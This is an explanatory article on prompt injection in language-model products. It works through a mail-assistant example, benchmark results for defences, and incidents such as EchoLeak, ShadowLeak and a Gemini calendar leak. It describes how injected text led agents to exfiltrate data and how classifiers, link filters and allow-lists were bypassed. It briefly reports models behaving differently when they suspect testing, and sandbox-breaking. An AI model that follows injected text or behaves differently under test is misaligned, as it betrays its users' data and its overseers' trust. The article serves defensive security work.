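# Insecure design in language-model products: untrusted input, broad tool access and how to build security in

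## What happens to text inside a language-model product?

Insecure design is a weakness in a product's structure rather than a mistake in its code. In products that use language models, the term mainly refers to placing text from strangers in the same input as the product's own instructions, then acting on the output with a user's full permissions. Anyone who can write an email, a web page or a product review may then be able to influence what the product does with somebody else's data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warned that developers are on course to embed language models in most applications, and that a wave of breaches may follow if they do not design for the problem.

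A language model (LLM) is a program that continues text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. The prompt is all the text the model receives at once, including the developer's instructions, the user's request and any content the software has fetched. A model on its own can only produce text, so developers give it tools, which are functions for tasks such as searching files or sending mail. When the model outputs a tool call, the surrounding software can run the function. An agent is a language model run in a loop with software that carries out its tool calls.

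For example, a company might give its staff a mail assistant with three tools, which read the user's inbox, search the company's files, and send mail from the user's address. An employee types, "Read today's mail from Dana and send her the file she asks for." Dana works for one of the company's customers.

### One request, step by step

The software first assembles the prompt. The developer has already written general instructions and defined each tool with a name, a plain-text description and a schema that lists its arguments. *Define tools*, in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, shows how the company's interface joins these pieces into one block of text: a statement that tools are available, formatting rules, the tool definitions, and then the developer's instructions. The employee's sentence comes after that block.

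The model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens. OpenAI documents the format for its open gpt-oss models. Special markers show where each message begins and ends, and a header gives the message one of five roles: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. The roles are ranked in that order, highest first, and the model applies the ranking when instructions conflict. This is a learned tendency, because OpenAI trains models to prioritise instructions by the trust level of their source. Nothing in the format itself stops low-ranking text from affecting the output.

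For the request about Dana, the model first outputs a short structured block containing the name of the inbox tool and two arguments, the sender and the date. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own." The application's code extracts the arguments and contacts the mail server using an access token, a digital key that the employee granted when connecting the mailbox. The mail server treats the request as the employee's own.

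The software then adds the tool's result, Dana's mail, to the prompt and runs the model again on the whole text, including the original messages and the model's tool call. In Anthropic's format, described in *Handle tool calls*, developers return the result in a message with the role "user", inside a special block for tool results. OpenAI's format gives the result its own role, which ranks lowest. In both formats, Dana's words are in the same sequence as the developer's instructions.

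On the second pass, the model proposes a file search using terms taken from Dana's mail. The code runs the search with the employee's access to the company's files and appends the results. On the third pass, the model proposes a call to the sending tool with an address, a text and an attachment, and the code sends the message from the employee's account. Finally, the model returns an ordinary sentence, such as "The file is on its way." This output contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

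This loop does not require the developer to put a check between a proposed call and its execution. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* describes a ready-made runner that executes the tools and returns the results automatically. Anthropic runs web search and page fetching on its own servers and usually feeds the output back to the model before the application receives a response. Text from the open web can therefore enter the prompt without passing through the developer's code. The schema offers little protection either. It can require a well-formed address in the recipient field, but it cannot establish whether the address came from the employee or from a line in Dana's mail.

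Many products connect their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), the standard's software kits had passed 400 million downloads a month by July 2026. In the design described in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), each supplier of tools runs a server, while the application, or host, keeps the full conversation and enforces consent and security policy. The mail and the files could come from two servers that cannot see each other, and the host would still combine their output in one prompt. People disagree about whether the standard is to blame for the consequences.

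### Who wrote what, and where trust changes

Untrusted content is text that someone other than the product's developer or user may have written or altered. Dana's mail counts as untrusted even if she is honest, because somebody else may have written it in her name or from her account. The table lists the text of the request in the order it enters the prompt.

| Text in the prompt | Who wrote it | How far the product can trust it |
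|---|---|---|
| General instructions and tool definitions | Developer | Fully |
| "Read today's mail from Dana…" | User | As far as the user's own permissions go |
| Call to the inbox tool | Model, from the developer's and user's text | As far as the user |
| Dana's mail | Outsider | Not at all |
| Call to the file-search tool | Model, with Dana's mail in the prompt | No further than Dana |
| Contents of the file | A colleague, or anyone else who could edit or supply it | Not at all, unless the product knows its origin |
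| Call to the sending tool | Model, with all of the above in the prompt | No further than the least trusted author |

*Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, an article by the security consultancy NCC Group, gives a rule for grading the model's own output. A model that reads from several sources should be trusted only as much as the author of the least trusted one. If a prompt combines a developer's fixed text, a user's question and public product reviews, the output deserves only as much trust as a reviewer. A summary of an untrusted text may still carry the outsider's influence, so any later call that has the summary in its prompt gets the same low grade.

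A trust boundary is a point where data passes from a less trusted party to a component with more authority. The mail assistant has one where Dana's mail enters the prompt and another where the model's tool call reaches the code that holds the employee's token. There is no boundary inside the prompt. David C writes that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data", since they process all of it as text to continue. But at the second boundary, ordinary software receives the tool call and can apply fixed rules to it.

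The developer chooses whose permissions that code uses. Some products run every call under a service account with access to all the company's data. NCC Group recommends using the credentials of the user's current session, which the application should supply without showing them to the model. The usual access checks then apply to each call, and if the developer forgets to write a check, the call is refused instead of allowed. This stops the mail assistant from opening files that the employee isn't allowed to open, but it doesn't protect files that the employee is allowed to open and Dana isn't.

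### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Suppose the mail in Dana's name contains text that leads the model to attach a confidential file, or to send the right file to a different address. This is prompt injection, in which text in the prompt makes the model follow the wishes of whoever wrote that text instead of the developer's or user's. It is indirect when the text arrives in fetched content, as here, and direct when its author types it into the product. In David C's example, a recruitment system scores CVs, and an applicant hides text in a CV to get an interview. NCC Group prefers to call the indirect kind "cross-user prompt injection" because one person's text takes effect in another person's session.

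David C defines prompt injection as occurring when developers combine their instructions with untrusted content in a single prompt, then treat the response as if a robust boundary separated the two. By this definition, the weakness exists as soon as the developer builds the product, even if nobody has attacked it.

As in many office tasks, a complication here is that the employee has told the assistant to do something Dana asks for, so one request in her mail is legitimate. She may name a file, presumably one the employee would be content for her to have, but she may not ask for the payroll or add a recipient. These limits depend on what the employee meant to delegate, and the assistant can't read them from Dana's mail. The employee also left most of them out of the one-sentence request.

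The assistant is what security engineers have long called a confused deputy, a program induced to use its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Dana cannot log in to the company's file store, but she can write to the assistant, which can. The file store checks the token, finds it valid and releases the document. David C argues that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but that a language model is "inherently confusable", so builders have to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack. He suggests that a language model may not be a good fit for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

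The most direct way to reduce the impact is least privilege, which means giving a component only the permissions its current task needs. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), a guide for software teams, traces the principle to the computer scientist Jerome Saltzer. The request about Dana requires reading one day's mail from one sender, opening one file and sending one message to one address. If the product lets the model read the whole mailbox, open every file and write to anyone, the extra access is available to whoever gains influence over the model.

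In a stricter version, which David C also passes on from an exchange between the software developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, a model's privileges should drop to those of whichever party's text it is processing. Applied literally, this rule would remove the mail assistant's file search as soon as it opened Dana's mail, because Dana has no right to search the company's files, and the employee's request would fail. The rule is sound as security, but this kind of product is difficult to secure because its task requires an outsider's text and an insider's authority together.

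To steal data, an attacker also needs an outward channel, which is any means by which data can leave the product. The sending tool is the obvious one here, but removing it might still leave others. *Agentic AI and Security* points to comments on an issue tracker that turns out to be public, documents that an agent can share, and web images. When a program loads an image from the web, the owner of the server can log the requested address, along with any data in it. A mail assistant that displays web images in its answers may therefore have an outward channel that isn't listed among its tools.

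### When the user is the untrusted party

In the mail assistant, the user is an employee, and the data at risk are those the employee can reach. Anyone can use a public shopping assistant, where the data at risk belong to the shop and its other customers. Direct prompt injection therefore matters more here than inside a company, where it would mostly let employees misuse their own access. A customer may try to make the model change a price or open another customer's order.

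The defence is to give the model no authority that the customer lacks. NCC Group advises that a model which reads an ordinary user's input should not have access to administrator functions, and that any function it calls should require the same session token as the customer's browser. Kearns (2026), in *MCP in production*, similarly says that the token for a tool that adds goods to a cart must be scoped narrowly enough that one user's agent cannot access another user's cart. With these limits, a customer who gains full control of the model's tool calls can do roughly what the shop's ordinary pages already allow.

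The people who write product titles and reviews are another group of outsiders at the same shop. NCC Group describes an assistant that reads this text and buys goods for a customer, so a stranger could use a title or review to steer it towards an expensive item. The customer, whom the shop treats as untrusted, needs protection from the reviewers. Which text counts as untrusted depends on whose authority the next tool call will use.

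### How prompt injection differs from command injection

The name "prompt injection" recalls an older class of attack, in which a program runs an outsider's text as a command. The best-known form is SQL injection, named after the language that programs use to query most databases. If the mail assistant's file-search tool pasted the search term directly into its query, the database could execute any commands the term contained. The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the fixed query and the search term separately, so the database never interprets the term as an instruction. According to David C, SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare in websites, after a decade of breaches led to better defaults.

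Both attacks exploit trust in input, and a single request can involve both, since Dana's mail shapes the search term and the search term goes into the query. Parameterising the query completely fixes the command injection but does nothing about the prompt injection. The term is now harmless to the database, yet the search tool still returns the confidential file that the term describes, and the sending tool still sends it. This happens without a bug in any of the code, because the outsider's text determined the arguments.

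For the same reason, isolating the tools helps less than it may seem to. *Agentic AI and Security* notes that an MCP server with no language model inside it is an ordinary script, which is not prone to mistaking data for instructions. Running it in a container, an isolated environment with limited access to the machine, guards against faults in the server, but Dana's mail still passes through the server into the prompt, as the employee requested.

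Specialists disagree about how useful older attacks are as a guide. NCC Group likens a model's ability to follow instructions to a browser's ability to run JavaScript, a normal feature that becomes dangerous when a stranger's code runs in another user's session. David C considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous, because databases and browsers process code and data differently and a fix can enforce that difference, while a model only predicts the next token. Both nevertheless want the software around the model to supply the separation that the model lacks. In the mail assistant, the code that holds the employee's token would have to decide whether this attachment may go to this address, regardless of which text led the model to propose sending it.

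## Can filtering or training make untrusted text safe?

A parameterised query protects a database because the database fixes the command before the value arrives. The mail assistant's file-search tool might use this one:

```sql
SELECT location FROM files WHERE title = ?
```

The program sends this line first. The database parses it, determines which table to read and what to return, and keeps the question mark as an empty slot. The program then sends the value, for example "Dana's contract", and the database compares all of it, including the apostrophe, with the titles in the table. If the program had pasted that title into the query instead, the apostrophe could have ended the quoted text too early, and the database would have tried to parse the remaining letters as part of the command.

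Many prompt templates look like this query but are closer to the one with the title pasted in. A developer writes a fixed instruction, such as "Summarise this mail", and leaves a slot for the mail. The software fills the slot before the model produces any output, and the model then works from the combined text. Putting the instruction first doesn't help, because every token in the prompt can affect what follows. Current models give developers no equivalent of the separate step.

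### Is a language model inherently confusable?

David C based his December 2025 argument on this difference. He sees the same pattern in other classic weaknesses, such as buffer overflows, where input spills into memory that the program uses for something else. Some ARM processors tag memory with its purpose and enforce the tags. A model that only predicts the next token has no such distinction to enforce. He argues that filters, data marking and training all try to add a distinction that the technology lacks, so they can lower the risk but not remove it.

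In one place he thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection, and in another he argues that the risk "can't be mitigated". The second claim is stronger because it is about the nature of language models, while the first only predicts that engineers may never find a complete fix.

Two preprints from 2026 support the strong version, but only under stated conditions. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove that perfect prevention is mathematically impossible in models that represent instructions and data in one shared space without enforcing a separation between them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) argues that training alone cannot guarantee this separation if the model can use only the tokens and its own computation. The markers that show a message's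 role are also tokens, and outsiders can imitate them. A guarantee would need a trusted component outside the model to record where each piece of text came from.

Neither argument rules out a different kind of model. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* points out that ordinary computers also keep code and data in the same memory, and that engineers gradually added protections to hardware, running software and programming languages. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) tries to do something comparable inside a language model by changing the embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters the model. In an ordinary model, the word "send" has the same embedding whether the developer or Dana wrote it, but ASIDE gives it one embedding as an instruction and another as data. An instruction token keeps its usual embedding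 *e*, while a data token enters as *Re*, where *R* is a fixed rotation that takes the numbers in pairs and turns each pair by 90 degrees, so (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The surrounding software decides which text to rotate, so nothing written in an email can change whether that email is marked as data.

Zverev and colleagues added the rotation to six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and trained them on about 52,000 ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks. They measured separation with 9,160 test pairs, placing an unrelated instruction either among the instructions or in the data. A model scores well if it carries out the unrelated instruction only when it appears among the instructions. ASIDE raised the scores by 12 to 44 percentage points over ordinary models that had the same training and markers around the data, mostly with little loss of usefulness. The average success rate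 of injections fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. When the researchers gave the injected text an instruction's embedding, the models followed it almost twice as often, which suggests that the rotation itself provides much of the protection.

This evidence counts against the idea that a language model can't represent the difference between instructions and data, but it doesn't restore the guarantee that a parameterised query gives. A simple classifier could tell them apart perfectly using ASIDE's first-layer representations, yet the models still followed some injected text. An earlier method, which adds a learned offset to the embeddings of data, also made the two perfectly distinguishable in the first layer but gave almost no protection on average. A processor can block memory tagged as data from running, whereas ASIDE passes the label to learned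 layers that may or may not act on it. "Inherently" is therefore a fair description of the models in today's products, but nobody has shown that it must hold for every future design. The ASIDE tests also used single exchanges, whereas an agent reads outside text and calls tools in a loop.

It is also hard to define what to separate. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats the separation of instructions from data, "if attainable", as an open research problem and calls for a precise definition. Dana's mail shows why this is hard, since one request in it is legitimate. Her mail could instead contain no instructions, only a false statement about which file is the contract. Even perfect separation would not stop that statement from influencing the search.

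### Blocked phrases and classifiers

If the model can't enforce the boundary, a developer may try to keep hostile text away from it. The crudest filter blocks incoming text that contains phrases known from earlier attacks. David C advises being wary of this approach because attackers can rephrase the same request in endless ways. The filter stops people who copy a published attack word for word, but it can also block a harmless email from a security team that quotes the phrase as a warning.

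A classifier is a separate model that labels input or output safe or unsafe by its resemblance to training examples, without needing an exact match. The product discards whatever the classifier flags. Several well-known classifiers are based on BERT, an older and much smaller kind of language model, and their developers trained them on a mix of harmless prompts and known attacks.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two such classifiers on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, messaging, banking and travel tasks. The agent ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The tests covered 420 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, using five fixed attacks, which are texts prepared in advance and not adjusted to the defence. Without a defence, the attacks achieved the attacker's goal in an average of 13.5% of attempts. PromptGuard, one of the classifiers,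 cut this to 4.6%. It stopped two of the five attacks completely, but a third succeeded slightly more often than with no defence.

PromptGuard also reduced the share of user tasks the agent finished during the attacks, from 33.1% to 18.1%. When a classifier of this kind flags a tool result, the agent loses the whole result, including the parts it needs. The mail assistant would lose Dana's legitimate request along with the injected text.

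### Marking outside text and training the model

Data marking leaves outside text in the prompt but tells the model where it begins and ends. In spotlighting, which Microsoft researchers published in 2024, the developer puts markers around outside text and instructs the model to treat it as data. A related technique, sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text. In tests by He and colleagues, spotlighting lowered average attack success only from 13.5% to 11.0%, while sandwiching lowered it to 6.6%. On a second model, Qwen3-4B, when the outside text imitated the format of a conversation, attacks succeeded about 46% of the time with or without the markers. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes markers and role labels as useful engineering practices that do not create a hard security boundary.

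StruQ combines marking with training. Its developers reserve special tokens for the boundary between instructions and data, then train the model on examples with injected text in the data part. The correct answer in each example is the one the model should give without the injected text, so the model learns to continue with the original task.

OpenAI trains models to rank messages by their source, a method known as the instruction hierarchy. SecAlign uses pairs of responses to the same contaminated prompt and trains the model to make the response that serves the user more likely relative to the one that follows the injected text. In tests on Llama by He and colleagues, fixed attacks succeeded only 0.8% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, a later version aimed at agents. However, the agent finished only 29.9% of its tasks when there was no attack, down from 40.2%. A model can learn to resist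 injections partly by stopping whenever data look suspicious, which also stops legitimate work.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open model from 2025 trained to follow the instruction hierarchy, did much worse. The same five attacks succeeded in 47.3% of cases on average. The training may still have had some effect, but there was no version of the model without it for comparison.

### What happens when attackers adapt

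Fixed attacks are a weak test, since a real attacker who fails can try something else. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against attacks that adapted when they failed. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Ten of the defences targeted prompt injection, and the other two mainly targeted jailbreaks, in which the user tries to obtain forbidden content.

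The researchers assumed that the attacker knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power, which is a standard assumption in security. Their automated attacks repeatedly proposed texts, scored the results and used the scores to improve the next proposals. For each defence they chose the method they expected to work best, and they checked the successes by hand. They also held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to defeat some of the defences.

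The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12 defences, but adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them. StruQ failed in every case the team tried. Its training had taught the model to recognise certain attacks, but the model still treated text that looked as if it came from the developer as authoritative. The table compares some of these results with those for fixed attacks.

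| Defence | Fixed attacks that succeeded | User tasks finished during attacks | Tasks finished without attacks | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | 33.1% | 40.2% | – |
| Spotlighting | 11.0% | 28.9% | 34.0% | Over 95% |
| Sandwiching | 6.6% | 34.6% | 36.1% | Over 95% |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 4.6% | 18.1% | 32.0% | Over 90% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 2.5% | 29.5% | 35.1% | 71% |
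| Meta-SecAlign (training) | 0.8% | 32.6% | 29.9% | 96% |

The first three columns of figures come from He and colleagues, who used Llama 3.1 8B throughout. The last comes from Nasr and colleagues, who used different models and test conditions and warn against using their figures to rank defences. The table can't show exactly how much adapting an attack raises its success rate, but it does show that a low success rate for fixed attacks is poor evidence of safety.

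Keeping the defense secret did not help much either. MELON, another of the 12, runs the agent a second time without the user's request. If the same tool call appears again, the outside text probably caused it, and MELON raises an alarm. The design depended on outsiders not knowing about the second run, but the automated attack succeeded in 76% of cases without information about this check and in 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

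Nasr and colleagues found that many successful attack texts were not obviously harmful and contained no clear attempt to override the user. A classifier strict enough to catch them would also reject a lot of ordinary mail. Combining several classifiers did not solve this. The researchers still consider classifiers worth having as part of a defence, since they're easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks.

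People remained better attackers than software. On a selected set of tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded on every test. Surviving an automated test is therefore some evidence that a product resists attack, but a determined person might still break it.

### Does training on more attacks help?

Developers commonly run automated attack tools against their own models, collect the attacks that work and train the model to resist them. A study by He and colleagues tested the assumption that a larger collection produces a safer agent, using two published tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against the model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded at least once on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

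The researchers then trained separate copies of the model on each collection and tested them against three unfamiliar attacks, two of which could adapt. They scored each copy by the highest success rate among the three attacks. After reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, that rate was 47.5% for the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection and 27.5% for the other. The larger collection also gave the weaker defence in two of the three remaining comparisons, which used a different model or training method.

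The finding compares two trained agents, so it doesn't show that training made an agent easier to hijack than leaving it untrained. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, notes that the main gap is 19 tasks against 11, out of only 40. The other three gaps are one or two tasks each, and one of them favours the larger collection. On Llama, the two collections were almost the same size. The results are good evidence that more attacks do not guarantee a better defence, but weak evidence that they usually produce a worse one.

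He and colleagues suggest that the tools had repeatedly found the same few strategies. Both tools reward variety but measure it mainly in the wording, so a tool can earn the reward by rephrasing an existing attack. To test this explanation, the researchers sorted the attacks by strategy and measured how well each collection covered an unfamiliar set of attacks. Both collections' coverage soon stopped growing. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a language model did the grading and nobody had checked its grades against human judgement.

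Their own system, PIPETTE, gives the attack tool an extra reward when an attack succeeds with a new strategy. It also trains the agent to check the latest tool result for any attempt to redirect the task, and then to check whether each planned tool call serves a goal that the user authorised. Outside text may supply information for that goal but may not add a new one. For the mail assistant, this rule is more useful than ignoring every request from Dana, though the model still has to judge what the employee meant.

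This training worked much better than the earlier methods. On gpt-oss-20b, the stronger of two adaptive attacks succeeded on 92.5% of the 40 tasks before the training and 10% after it. On a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, the success rate fell from 70% to 5%. The trained Qwen agent completed almost as many ordinary tasks as before, but somewhat fewer when under attack.

These figures come from the developers of PIPETTE, and the attacks were weaker than those in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The attacking model had only 4 billion parameters, and the researchers used the attack tools' standard prompts without tailoring them to PIPETTE. Such choices can greatly affect the results. The stronger attack in this study succeeded against Meta-SecAlign in 12.5% of cases, while Nasr and colleagues broke it in 96% of theirs. Part of the difference may be due to the small Llama model used here,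 since attacks on it succeeded in only 17.5% of cases even with no defence. PIPETTE's low rates are promising, but they won't be established until other researchers attack it with knowledge of its design.

### What developers report about their own models

Companies publish injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt-injection evaluation in the card. Anthropic tested the model's behaviour as an agent without the safeguards it adds in production, so its own products may be better protected. The card also warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions.

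These results are self-reported. An improvement over the previous model shows the direction of change, but to judge the remaining risk, a builder also needs the attack success rate, the number of attempts behind it and whether the attacker could learn from failures. The rates for gpt-oss-20b show how much the conditions matter. One adaptive attack succeeded on 50% of tasks with up to 250 attempts at each, and the other on 92.5% with up to 248. University researchers, not OpenAI, reported these rates, but they are weak evidence about the company's strongest systems because gpt-oss-20b is a small open model. Nasr and colleagues report a success rate above 90% against Google's Model Armor classifier, used with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind staff took part in that work, so it is not fully independent.

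A model's injection rate in these tests may also not carry over to a customer's mailbox if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than the company's other recent models. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

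### How a small rate grows with repeated attempts

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability *p* each time, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

An attack with a 1% success rate has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. The chance reaches 50% at 69 attempts. Lowering the success rate to 0.1% reduces the chance over 100 attempts to about 10%, but over 1,000 attempts it is again about 63%. In general, if the success rate is ten times lower, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance.

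The same formula converts the results for gpt-oss-20b into success rates per attempt. A 92.5% chance of success within 248 attempts corresponds to about 1% per attempt, so an agent that resists 99 attacks in 100 can still fail on almost every task if the attacker keeps trying. After PIPETTE's training, the chance of success within 248 attempts was 10%, which corresponds to about 0.04% per attempt.

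Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the danger. If a model always gives the same output for the same prompt, sending one text 100 times is no better than sending it once. The average rate may also hide large differences between tasks. If an attack always works on one task in a hundred and never on the others, its average success rate is 1%, but 100 attempts at a randomly chosen task still have only a 1% chance of success. But an attacker who learns from each failure can raise the success rate, and the formula will then underestimate the danger. The adaptive tests are informative because they directly measure the result of a whole series of attempts.

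### Where a low rate may be enough

It is reasonable to pursue lower attack success rates even if they never reach zero, because every extra attempt takes the attacker some effort. The adaptive attacks in the study by He and colleagues could require hundreds of runs of the agent for one task, along with calls to two other models. Someone sending the same crude text to thousands of strangers may not go to that trouble.

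An outsider may also have less information than the attackers in these studies. The automated attackers in the PIPETTE tests could see every tool call the agent made, and those in *The Attacker Moves Second* received the classifiers' confidence scores. Dana, or someone using her name, would normally see only whether a reply came back. This lack of information is less of an obstacle if the attacker can open an account with the same product and practise on it in private.

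Failed attempts can also expose the attacker. David C recommends logging enough to notice failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need to refine the attack. Suppose each failed attempt has a 5% chance of being detected, and detection ends the attack. An attacker with a 1% success rate who keeps trying would then succeed before being detected about 17% of the time. At a success rate of 0.1%, that falls to about 2%. Without monitoring, both attackers would eventually succeed if they could keep trying indefinitely. Lowering the success rate therefore helps more in a product whose operators watch for failures and respond to them.

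How low the success rate of attacks must be depends on what a success would give the attacker. A tool that summarises public product reviews and can't call any other tool might produce a misleading summary, and a shop may be willing to accept that occasionally. The mail assistant can open any file the employee can open and send it to anyone, so one successful attack could disclose the payroll, which can't be undone. For a product like this, filters and training can reduce the number of successful injections, but the builder also has to limit what the assistant can do when one succeeds.

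## Which design decisions let untrusted text cause harm?

In most published cases of prompt injection, the damage depended on a feature added for convenience. Seven such design decisions come up repeatedly, and several products combined two or three of them.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explained that an agent is vulnerable to data theft if it can access private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out. If one of the three is missing, injected text may still do damage, but it can't send private data to the attacker.

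Willison listed 17 products and features in which researchers had reported this kind of theft between April 2023 and June 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Amazon Q. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel that let data out, though the models could presumably still follow injected text. People who connect tools from several suppliers themselves cannot get this kind of fix, because no single vendor controls the combination. A single tool can also supply all three parts. GitHub's official MCP server could read public issues that anyone can write, open private code, and publish changes where outsiders could see them.

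The mail assistant also has all three. It reads outside text from three sources: incoming mail, attachments, and company files that outsiders supplied. It can reach two private stores, the mailbox and the company's files. It can send data out in two ways, through its sending tool and through web images in its answers. Stealing data takes one of each, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 routes.

| Version of the mail assistant | Outside sources | Private stores | Outward channels | Routes |
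|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Without web images | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Without web images or the sending tool | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| As described, plus a shared calendar | 4 | 3 | 3 | 36 |

Removing web images halves the number of routes, but an attacker needs only one that works, and the six that remain may include the easiest. The number reaches zero only when the builder removes every item in one column. A useful feature can quickly add routes. The calendar in the last row adds one item to each column, because invitations bring in outside text, appointments are private data, and other people can read shared entries.

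A builder can easily overlook a way for data to leak outside the customer's network. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a flaw that affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when users connected it to Gmail and web browsing. An email could lead the agent to visit a web address that contained data from the inbox. The request came from the service's servers, so the customer's browser and security software might have no record of it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August.

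### Outside text shares a prompt with private data

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions using mail, documents and chats. It uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. Those passages can include an email from an outsider, which then enters the same prompt as the company's confidential files, even if the employee never opened it.

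Researchers at Aim Security found that a single email to an employee could make Microsoft's Copilot leak confidential data, and they reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstructed the case from public information. The email could lead Copilot to put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's program would then load the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker's server.

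Microsoft had three safeguards against this. A classifier scanned for injected instructions, but it passed text that read like an ordinary business request. A filter removed outside links from answers but missed links written in an alternative format. A list of approved sites limited where images could come from, but it included a Microsoft service that would fetch other addresses on request.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the details became public, and said it knew of no customers who had been attacked through it. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

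All three safeguards had gaps that Microsoft could close, but Aim's researchers attributed EchoLeak to design flaws typical of RAG assistants, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. In TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, they argue that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data at all. By contrast, Microsoft's entry in the public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, puts the flaw in a general class of injection weaknesses, in which a program fails to neutralise special elements in its output before another component uses them. This fairly describes the links and images, but the email itself had no special element to neutralise.

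Reddy and Gujral turn this principle into a rule for retrieval. The software sorts content into levels by how much the company trusts its source, then answers each question from a single level. Internal sources are the default, and outside mail enters the prompt only if the user asks for it. An email from a stranger would never contribute to an answer about an internal project. The drawback is that some useful questions need both levels, such as "Does Dana's latest mail agree with our contract?"

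The two researchers compared these repairs only in theory and did not test them. They expect the retrieval rule to keep trust levels from mixing, and strict limits on image loading to block the automatic leak, which the retrieval rule would not stop. A builder would need both, because users will sometimes ask for outside mail.

Perplexity's Comet browser also had this weakness. Perplexity hired the security company Trail of Bits to test the browser before launch. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) reports four techniques that extracted private information from a user's Gmail account through the browser's assistant. It links the flaws to a failure to treat outside content as untrusted.

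### The agent holds all the user's permissions

Connecting an account once and then asking for anything is convenient. Google's Gemini assistant can read a user's calendar, including event titles, times, attendees and descriptions, and can also create events. Anyone who can send the user an invitation can write an event description that Gemini may later read.

In January 2026, the security company Miggo showed how these permissions could combine to leak private data. Its researchers sent a calendar invitation with injected text in the description. The text had no effect until the user asked Gemini an ordinary question about the day's schedule. Gemini then wrote a summary of the user's private meetings into a new event and told the user that the time was free. In many company calendars, the sender could read the new event.

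Creating an event can pass data to an outsider, though few developers would think of it as sending a message. Security company Praetorian warns more broadly, according to The Hacker News, that data may leak through any field, log, database entry or file a model can write to. A developer listing the ways data can leave a system should therefore include every place where the model can write and an outsider can read.

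Google already had a separate language model that looked for malicious prompts, but that model did not stop the attack. The injected text was a request that a user could plausibly make, and it was harmful only because somebody else had written it. Google has since confirmed and mitigated the flaw.

A structural fix would apply least privilege to each request. To answer "Am I free on Saturday?", an assistant needs only the times of Saturday's events. It doesn't need to read their descriptions or create anything. If the user asks for a new event, the software can keep it private until the user chooses who may see it. Either limit would have blocked this leak even if the model had followed the injected text.

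### The product checks only one entrance

Developers often put a filter on the chat window because they expect trouble there. Leaving other inputs unfiltered saves work and keeps features such as product search fast, but text from those inputs may reach the same model.

SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* describes an example from the vendor Rein Security. A large retailer's shopping assistant had a filter that kept chat conversations about shopping. According to Rein, the app's ordinary search field had weaker filtering, so injected text could enter there. A product comparison feature also fetched text from outside websites. Rein says it combined these weaknesses with others until it could run its own code in the system behind the assistant.

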